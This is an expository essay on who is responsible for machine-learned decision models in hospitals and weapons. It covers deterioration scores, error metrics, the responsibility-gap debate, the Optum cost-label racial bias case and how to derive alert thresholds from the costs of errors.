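# Human responsibility for machine-learned decision models in medicine and weapons: criteria, validation and real-world performance

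## What has to be answered for, and by whom

A decision model is a computer model, trained on past data, that gives each new case a score or category on which people or machines act. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who are getting worse. Armed forces use them to find vehicles and people in drone video. The output is only a number on a screen or a box around a truck, but it may lead to a transfer to intensive care or to an air strike.

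People are responsible for the results of using a model because they choose what it should predict, whether it is ready for use, and how closely to watch it afterwards. Assigning that responsibility means finding out who made each choice. Following one hospital score from its data to the bedside gives an idea of how many choices there are.

### From patient data to a clinician's action

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon need emergency care. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released it in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. Staff at one of them, Stanford Hospital in California, have published a detailed account of how they did so.

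Training uses past cases, each with inputs (here 31 clinical measures from the patient's record) and a label, the recorded answer from which the model learns. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), Epic labelled a patient as deteriorating if staff called an emergency team or moved the patient to intensive care within 12 hours, or if the patient died within 38 hours. People at Epic chose those events and time limits, and they chose whose records to use. They left out labour and delivery patients and have not published detailed demographic information about the rest.

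The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the risks fit the labels as closely as possible. People choose the inputs, the labels and the type of model, but not the individual weights. They should also hold back some cases for testing, because a model can fit its training cases well and fail on new ones.

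Once installed, the model produces a score from 0 to 100 for every inpatient every 15 minutes. The hospital has to decide how to use it. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford decided. The team first ran the model on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 of which included an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. Stanford's clinicians asked how well the score predicted these events 6 to 18 hours ahead, since a shorter warning would leave too little time for treatment to work. Epic's own testing had not required a minimum warning time.

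The team then set the alert threshold at a score of 65. At that threshold, one in five alerts came before a real event. The alerts detected one in five events, so about 120 of the 152 events would have occurred without a warning.

Clinicians also shaped the alert, preferring to hear only about high-risk patients. The designers hid the exact score because the model was too inaccurate for a difference between two high scores to mean much. Instead, the alert stated a 1 in 5 chance that the patient would need a rapid response call or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours. A nurse or physician who received it would assess the patient, judge whether the alert made sense, and hold a short team meeting with a checklist. The hospital required no particular treatment and left that decision to the clinicians.

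A target-recognition model in a weapon is developed in much the same way. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides target recognition into detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, is a module that drone makers add to their aircraft. Its developer trained the model on open-source data to recognise tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. People decide which classes to include, how to label the images, how confident the model must be before it marks an object, and which classes the drone may attack. CSIS found that, as of 2025, humans in the Ukrainian forces still made the decision to engage. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported on a Swedish drone that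 had selected and bombed a target itself, relying on a map that people had drawn. In a case like that, people make many of the decisions before the flight.

Labelling for military models can be an industry of its own. *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency hired one company for up to seven years to label satellite and airborne imagery. Responsibility for the labels is easier to trace because a known company makes them under contract.

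### Counting the errors

"One in five" appeared twice in the Stanford figures, with a different meaning each time. A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate, shows the difference.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 30 of 125, or 24%. About three in four alerts that a nurse on this ward sees would be false, even though a specificity of 90% sounds high.

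The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the hospital moves the same model to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model flags 6 true cases and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops below 6%. Byrd and colleagues tested Epic's score at eight hospitals in the American Midwest, where only 0.7% of scores were followed by deterioration within 12 hours. At a threshold of 63.9, specificity was 99.2%, but the positive predictive value was 8.2% and sensitivity was 10.8%.

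Studies often also report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; Stanford's local test gave 0.70. Because the measure covers all thresholds, it is of little use for predicting how many false alarms a ward will get at the threshold it has chosen.

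### Written rules and learned models

Hospitals can also watch for deterioration without machine learning. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is a points system that a working party drew up for Britain's National Health Service. Staff score six measurements, such as pulse and temperature, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Breathing 25 or more times a minute scores 3 points, so a patient who breathes that fast and needs oxygen scores 5 even if everything else is normal. A score of 5 triggers an urgent review, and a score of 7 triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Under the guidance, the system is not to be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, and staff's own concern about a patient overrides a low score.

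Anyone who thinks 25 breaths a minute is the wrong cut-off can find the line and raise it with the body that wrote it. Epic's score offers no such line, partly for commercial reasons. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a study of a rival model, notes that Epic has not published the details of its score's structure, parameters or training, though the company could do so at any time.

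Publishing a model's weights would show how much each input counts, but the reasons lie in the training records and in what doctors were doing when they made them. Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*. If clinicians always withdraw care from patients with a certain brain injury, the records will show that all such patients die, and a model trained on those records will treat the injury as invariably fatal. The model learns this rule from the results of many separate bedside decisions, without anyone having written it. Liu and colleagues add that users often hold the model responsible for such biases and overlook the developer's decisions about the data.

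A readable rule can be at least as accurate as a learned model. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. It set each score's threshold to give a sensitivity close to that of the original NEWS at 5 points, which detects about half of all cases. The positive predictive value was 9.5% for NEWS, which uses simple arithmetic, 6.3% for Epic's learned model and 17.3% for eCART, another learned model. The study lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance for eCART, so independent confirmation of the eCART figure would be useful. A learned model can evidently do better or worse than simple arithmetic, and a hospital cannot tell which by reading the model, so somebody has to test it.

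### Three tasks

The human work around a decision model falls into three tasks.

*Setting the criteria* means choosing what the model predicts, what counts as a correct answer, which errors are worse, and the score that triggers action. In the Stanford case, Epic and the hospital each made some of these choices. Neither could have made them all, because Epic did not know how much warning Stanford's teams needed and Stanford had no say in the labels.

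*Validating* means establishing, before anyone relies on the finished model, that it performs well enough on cases outside its training data. A developer's own result does not establish this for every hospital. Epic at first reported an average area under the curve of 0.801, using each patient's highest score. Byrd and colleagues also used the highest score and got 0.685. They defined deterioration somewhat differently, which may account for some of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have had no way of knowing that the model could perform this much worse.

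*Checking performance in use* means finding out whether the model, and the arrangements around it, still work once people act on the output. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, did this at Stanford by comparing patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it. The two groups should be alike except that only the second set off an alert. At the threshold, emergency calls, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less frequent with the alert, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The study found no clear effect on deaths, and it could not separate the effects of the score, the alert and the team meeting.

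A model that performs well one year may not perform well the next. Hospitals change their equipment, and their patients change too. In war, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a change of uniform can be enough to cause errors in a model that classifies combatants.

Doing one task well does not make up for neglecting another. For example, if the label is a poor stand-in for what matters, thorough validation against it shows only that the model reliably predicts the label.

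### The parties

Five kinds of party share these tasks. The names differ between medicine and the military, but the positions correspond fairly well.

| Party | Part it plays | Hospital score | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses data and labels, trains the model | Epic | Defence company and its labelling contractors |
| Regulator or approving authority | Permits sale or fielding | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Officials who review and approve weapons |
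| Tester | Measures performance before use | Stanford's validation team | Military test organisation |
| Deployer | Puts the model to use and sets local procedures | Stanford Hospital | Armed force and its commanders |
| Operator | Acts on the output or supervises it | Nurse and physician | Drone pilot or weapon crew |

One organisation can hold several of these positions. Stanford was both tester and deployer, and its researchers later took part in the study of results. Sometimes no one holds a position. In October 2024, Edelson and colleagues counted only two general early warning scores with FDA clearance, and Epic's, the most widely available, was not one of them.

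### Four senses of "responsible"

Being responsible for a failure can mean any of four things. A person can *have the task*, meaning the work was theirs to do. A person or body can be *accountable*, with a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. And a person can *deserve blame* for falling short of what could reasonably be expected of them, given what they knew and could do.

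The four often apply to different people. In an invented case, a hospital assigns an analyst to compare alerts with outcomes every month. Her manager moves her to another project and lets the check lapse. New monitoring equipment then changes how breathing rates reach the record, scores drift downwards, and one night a patient deteriorates without an alert and dies.

The analyst had the task. The medical director, who approved the score for use, has to explain the failure to the hospital's board and perhaps to a regulator. The hospital may owe the family compensation, depending on local law. If anyone deserves blame, it is mainly the manager, who knew the check had stopped and did nothing about it. The night nurse was closest to the patient and is the person an angry family is most likely to name, yet she may have none of these four responsibilities for the missing alert.

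The fault here was an ordinary lapse that an inquiry could find by checking a staff rota. Blame is harder to place when everyone did their assigned work competently and the harm came from a pattern the model had learned from its training data without any of them knowing. People disagree about whether such a case leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

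## Whether people can be responsible for what a model has learned

The idea that learned models leave a responsibility gap comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias began with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a machine does what its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, having chosen to use it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement does not fit a machine that learns, because nobody can describe in advance everything it will do.

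Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons and argued that the machine could not take the blame either. Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough to foresee it.
2. No developer or operator can fully control or foresee what a learned model will do.
3. The model itself cannot be responsible.
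4. So for some of the harm that learned models cause, no one is responsible.

Matthias gave two reasons for the premise about foresight. A neural network, a model made of layers of adjustable weights, contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only check by giving it test cases and looking at the output. Some machines also keep learning while in use. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift's settings had changed since the manufacturer tested and sold it.

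Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, run by a very advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers did not intend the attack, and the commander who ordered the mission did not order the attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their officers' control but are too young to be responsible for what they decide to do. He argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

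Sparrow gives that aircraft something like beliefs and desires, which makes it very different from a model that draws boxes around trucks. For the weapons of his day, he accepted a comparison with long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot knows that a shell may land off target and is responsible for firing it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system often does not apply to another, and Sparrow's conclusion should not be extended to every weapon that contains a learned model. He also raises a much closer case, in which a fighter pilot relies on software to mark other aircraft as friend or foe and the marking is wrong. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible. Anyone who acts on a decision model's output is in a similar position.

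### Control and foresight

The premise about control is too strong if it means control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer or brake properly when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this example to explain *tracing*, which means following responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person controlled. Although nobody at a hospital controls the score that a model gives a patient, people did control the choice of labels, the tests and the decision to switch the model on.

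Whether the premise about foresight holds depends on what people have to foresee. In a footnote, Matthias rejected the reply that makers can predict a machine's errors statistically. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that an error rate does not identify the next victim. But the hospital at Stanford decided to use an alert that, in its own test, had missed four in five events. To make that decision, it needed to know how often the alert missed events, not which patients it would miss.

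A model that keeps learning in use is a harder case, but many decision models do not. If the weights stay fixed after training, testers can examine the model that people will later rely on, though the supplier may still update it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for AI systems that generate text, points out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. But an update, unlike the lift's adjustments to itself, is a human decision, and someone can be asked why they made it and whether they repeated the tests.

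### Unforeseeable or only untested

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The researchers who built it produced this flaw on purpose, as a demonstration, but a developer could produce it by accident. Anyone who tried such a classifier on a few huskies standing in snow would discover the flaw.

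Responsibility for a failure like this depends on whether a reasonable test would have revealed it, even if the developers truthfully say they did not foresee it. If such a test existed, the person whose job was to test the model has to explain why it was not run. A failure is unforeseeable if no competent person would have thought of a test that could reveal it, or if the only such test was out of all proportion to the risk. What counts as unforeseeable changes as knowledge grows. Now that the wolf example is well known, checking how a classifier responds to a changed background is an ordinary precaution. Once somebody has reported a failure, it is no longer unforeseeable, and responsibility depends on who was collecting the reports.

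People are therefore responsible for the criteria, the validation and the checks on performance in use. They choose what a model should predict, which errors to tolerate, how widely to test it and whether to compare its output with what happens later, even though they do not choose its individual weights. In making these choices, they have the control and knowledge that Matthias asked for. Chaturvedi and colleagues similarly argue that setting the threshold at which a system flags an output as doubtful is an accountability decision, since it trades false alarms against missed errors. A hospital that never checks its alerts against outcomes makes itself unable to answer for them because, as they also argue, an organisation cannot explain or correct an error it has no means of detecting.

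How much testing is reasonable remains disputed. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took proper care, and society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided that the risk is as low as technically feasible and is fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the proposal assumes, without showing, that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. The objection is a good one, because without an accepted standard, developers and critics can disagree about whether almost any failure was unforeseeable or negligent.

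### A false diagnosis, argued both ways

Matthias's medical example shows why these distinctions matter. Researchers had built a system that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Matthias thought it was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy woman could receive a positive result and go through weeks of fear and expense.

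Matthias held that nobody is responsible for her ordeal. The programmers did the best they could by shifting the errors towards the less dangerous kind, and everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. The staff on site could not check the result because the system was there to make up for the lack of an expert. Society had decided that the benefits were worth the risk.

It is an odd example for an argument about unpredictable machines, because the designers expected false alarms and had chosen to have more of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients who have a biopsy have cancer, and that the model detects 98 of the cancers and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Whoever chose that balance can explain to the woman that a stricter threshold might have spared her but would have missed more cancers, and can defend that reason even though she may think it a poor one.

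Someone also decided what would happen after a positive result. Matthias dismissed expert checking because there is no expert on site. A clinic could still send its 278 positive slides to a pathologist in a city, who would then read only those instead of all 1,000. The health authority would have a stronger defense for not doing this if it had considered the option and found it unaffordable than if it had never considered it.

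Suppose instead that the clinic's laboratory stains its slides differently from the laboratories that supplied the training images, and false alarms double to 360. Nobody tested the model on local slides before the clinic opened. Such a test could have revealed the problem, so the person who approved the model without one deserves at least part of the blame.

In another version, the false alarm comes from a harmless change in the cells that no pathologist has ever described. No reasonable test would have included it, so no one deserves blame for what happens to the first patient. By the tenth patient, somebody should have noticed that follow-up examinations kept finding no cancer. A gap in blame remains, but it is far narrower than the one Matthias described.

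The first patient may still be owed an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people who cause a harm they had a duty to guard against are *answerable* for it, meaning that they owe the victim an account of what they did, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. We would think badly of the driver if he said that it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an explanation, even if all he can say is that he did his best. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, and offers it as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof. If he is right, the premise about control and foresight holds for blame but not for the duty to answer.

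### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners in the debate about autonomous weapons hold that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that nobody had said precisely what this meant, and proposed two conditions that any system under such control must meet.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon and the people around it must be able to detect children and must hold back when they do. A system that hits the right target still fails this condition if it would have acted the same way had the morally relevant facts been different. The wolf classifier fails because it responds to snow.

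*Tracing*, a condition of control, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, while the commanders accept that concern but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

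Someone who has to assign responsibility can apply this test by naming a person and then looking for evidence that the person knows the model's error rates and knows that they will have to account for them. The test also gives suppliers duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot should check before takeoff that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A supplier that keeps the workings of its score secret makes the equivalent check harder for a hospital.

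The two conditions do not require a person to approve each action as it happens. Some critics of autonomous weapons think that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders need only follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that a procedure alone ensures that commanders understand the weapon. On their account, the people who drew the map for the Swedish drone that picked its own target could have control over the drone if they understood what it might mistake for a target in the mapped area. The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track and how reliable it must be, so two people can accept both conditions and still disagree about a particular weapon.

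### Many hands

Responsibility is also hard to trace when many people contribute to an outcome and each does a small, defensible part. Political theorists wrote about this "problem of many hands" in government long before machine learning became common. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with an automated car, where those involved include the driver, the manufacturer, two or more software companies, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences.

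Defensible choices can combine to produce a bad result. In a hypothetical hospital, a risk score flags 90 of every 100 patients who deteriorate when it is set to the developer's recommended threshold. False alarms overwhelm the nurses, so the hospital raises the threshold, and the score then flags 75. One ward also silences alerts for patients whom a doctor has seen in the past few hours, which leaves 60 alerts. The developer, the hospital and the ward each had a good reason, and no single choice lost more than 15 alerts. Nobody chose the combined loss of 40, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

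The model behaved as expected here. Anyone who had counted the alerts that reached a nurse could have found the loss, but nobody was assigned to count them. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, learned models make the problem worse because they bring more organisations into the chain and make it harder for each to see the effects of the others' contributions. The practical remedy is to give one person the task of measuring the whole arrangement and the authority to change it.

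Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility in the same sort of chain. Engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all have helped to cause the harm, and all had some duty to guard against it, so all are answerable. This helpfully corrects the view that dividing work leaves nobody responsible. It is less help to a bereaved family, who may hear honest accounts of many small decisions and still not learn why the alert failed.

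### One gap, several gaps or none

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. This is convincing for the duty to explain, since institutions do change who has to explain what. It is less convincing for blame, because however flexible the process is, it is still unfair to blame someone for what they could neither know nor prevent.

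Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their decisions to those affected | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
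| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Soldiers who know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully |

Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Software that explains its output might help the doctor, but it will not train the soldiers. A compensation fund can pay a victim even if no one explains the decision that caused the harm.

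### Deserved punishment

Similarly, someone can owe payment for harm without deserving punishment for it. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), notes that lawmakers can close a gap in compensation fairly easily, by making a company pay for harm whether or not it was at fault or by setting up an insurance fund. But on the retributive view, which Danaher uses, punishment is just only if the person deserves it. He takes this to require that they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness does not meet this standard, so a developer who tested a model with reasonable care but missed something clearly does not.

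People will still want someone punished. Danaher cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, in which people tended to match punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and to how blameworthy the offender was. He expects this desire to go unsatisfied more often as autonomous machines cause more of the harm. One danger is that people may punish a scapegoat instead, and the nurse or weapon operator closest to the event is an obvious candidate. Danaher confines the argument to highly autonomous robots and says that remotely controlled drones don't raise this problem, because their controllers are responsible. Decision models fall somewhere in between, depending on how much the person acting on the output can judge for themselves.

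Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It partly meets Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, since the person has agreed to the arrangement. But agreeing to be responsible does not make a general guilty of a crime that he neither intended nor could have foreseen, and punishing him as if he were guilty would not satisfy Danaher's standard. (Liability law and the doctrine of command responsibility have their own tests for who pays and who is punished.)

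A person can voluntarily take on the duty to explain, to put things right and to accept consequences such as losing a post. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Such a commitment may be most useful before any harm occurs, because an official who has to sign for a model has good reason to ask first what it predicts, who tested it and who will monitor it.

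## Setting the criteria: what the model predicts and which errors count more

Before training starts, someone has to turn a practical aim, such as helping the sickest patients, into something a computer can learn from records. This takes six choices, some of which developers consider carefully and others they settle by accepting whatever data or software setting is available.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who should be able to contest it | Record of a deliberate choice |
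|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome that matters | Developer, sometimes with the deployer | People whose treatment or safety depends on the decision | Statement of the decision the model will support and what that decision should achieve |
| Label | Developer's data team | Deployer and specialists in the field | List of the labels considered, with reasons for rejecting the others |
| Population | Developer, limited by the data it can get | Deployer, and groups missing from the data | Source and dates of the data, and which cases the team removed |
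| Permitted inputs | Developer, within the law | People whose data the model uses | List of inputs with a reason for each |
| Relative cost of errors | Often nobody explicitly | People who suffer from the errors | A stated ratio, the evidence for it and the people consulted |
| Threshold | Developer or deployer | Operators, and people harmed by misses or false alarms | Signed and dated decision giving the expected misses and false alarms, with a log of changes |

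People harmed by an error often can't object themselves, for example because they are unconscious patients or because an enemy army scored them in secret. A patient representative or a military lawyer has to object for them, and needs the record to do it well. The record should date from before the model went into use, because a reason written after a complaint is weak evidence of what the writer thought at the time.

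### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, used billing codes as its label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented case of a proxy failing.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model at a large academic hospital without naming it. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the model. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme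 if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom get to see together. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score.

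The gap came from the label. Optum's model predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, even though the developer left race out of the inputs.

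In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The increase measures the size of the disparity, and no retrained model achieved it.

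In a separate experiment, they trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
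| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. That is a loss if the programme exists to save money and hardly matters if it exists to improve health. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for before anyone can say which label is better. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the cost label reasonable on its face, since saving money was part of the aim. Predicting cost was also the industry norm. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models of this type, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

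Still, a health system that bought the model could have used its own records to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Now that the study has been published, any buyer can foresee such a gap.

The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

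The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then worked together on a better label for a future version, without pay for the researchers. The article reports only a successful test and a plan, so a hospital that buys a model of this kind should still ask what label it predicts.

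### Whose records, and which facts about them

Training data contain only recorded cases, and earlier decisions affect which cases are recorded. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan. When researchers measured the disparity in how a lending model treated different groups, they found a notably smaller disparity among approved applicants than among all applicants. A cancer model has the same weakness if it is trained only on patients whom a doctor had already sent for a biopsy.

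The deployer knows who its patients are, so it is in the best position to notice when they differ from the people in the training data. Epic left labour and delivery patients out of its training data, so a maternity ward would have good reason to object to using the score. Coston and colleagues ask developers to record where and when the data arose, which cases they filtered out, and how the people the model will score may differ. In one of their examples, a state starts requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected child abuse. Calls to its hotline increase, and a model trained mostly on earlier calls must score reports that nobody would have made before.

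Coston and colleagues ask for evidence that each input has a plausible connection to the outcome being predicted. Photographs of faces fail this test for predicting criminality. An input can pass without directly causing the outcome. Race, for example, was an established risk factor for death from Covid-19, plausibly in part because it affects access to health care. Whether to use such an input depends on how its use would affect the people it describes. Including race might direct more help to a group at greater risk, but in another model it could be a reason to refuse help. A model that leaves out race can still be unfair, as Optum's was.

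### Deriving the threshold from the cost of errors

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of having cancer, and a doctor must decide whether to operate. Let C_FN be the harm of missing a cancer (a false negative) and C_FP the harm of an unnecessary operation (a false positive), and suppose for now that correct decisions do no harm. If the doctor does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN. If the doctor operates, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Operating is better when

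p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

Anyone who knows a threshold can also work out the ratio it implies. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy only when the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10%, and who therefore treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At Stanford, one in five alerts came before a real event, and patients right at the threshold were probably at lower risk than the average patient above it. By this reasoning, the hospital was treating a missed event as at least four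 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule requires a *calibrated* model, meaning that about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk have the disease. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the area under the curve unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

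The simple formula also has to allow for the harm that patients suffer even when the decision is correct. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, do this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95 of every 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 of every 100 whose cancer doctors detect and treat, so detection spares 80. Unnecessary surgery severely harms 5 in 100 women with benign tumours. Using 80 instead of 95 for the harm of a miss gives 5/(5 + 80), a threshold of about 6%.

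Wynants and colleagues report ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, in a group where 41% of tumours were malignant. The table below shows what their figures imply for 1,000 such women. The last column shows how many would die or become severely ill because of an error, at the rates above.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors | Women severely harmed by errors |
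|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, from the costs of errors | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31%, fewest errors in these data | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 81 |

The threshold that produces the fewest errors harms more than twice as many women as the threshold that produces the most. A developer who reports that a model is "right 86% of the time" at a threshold of 31% has not disclosed this difference in harm.

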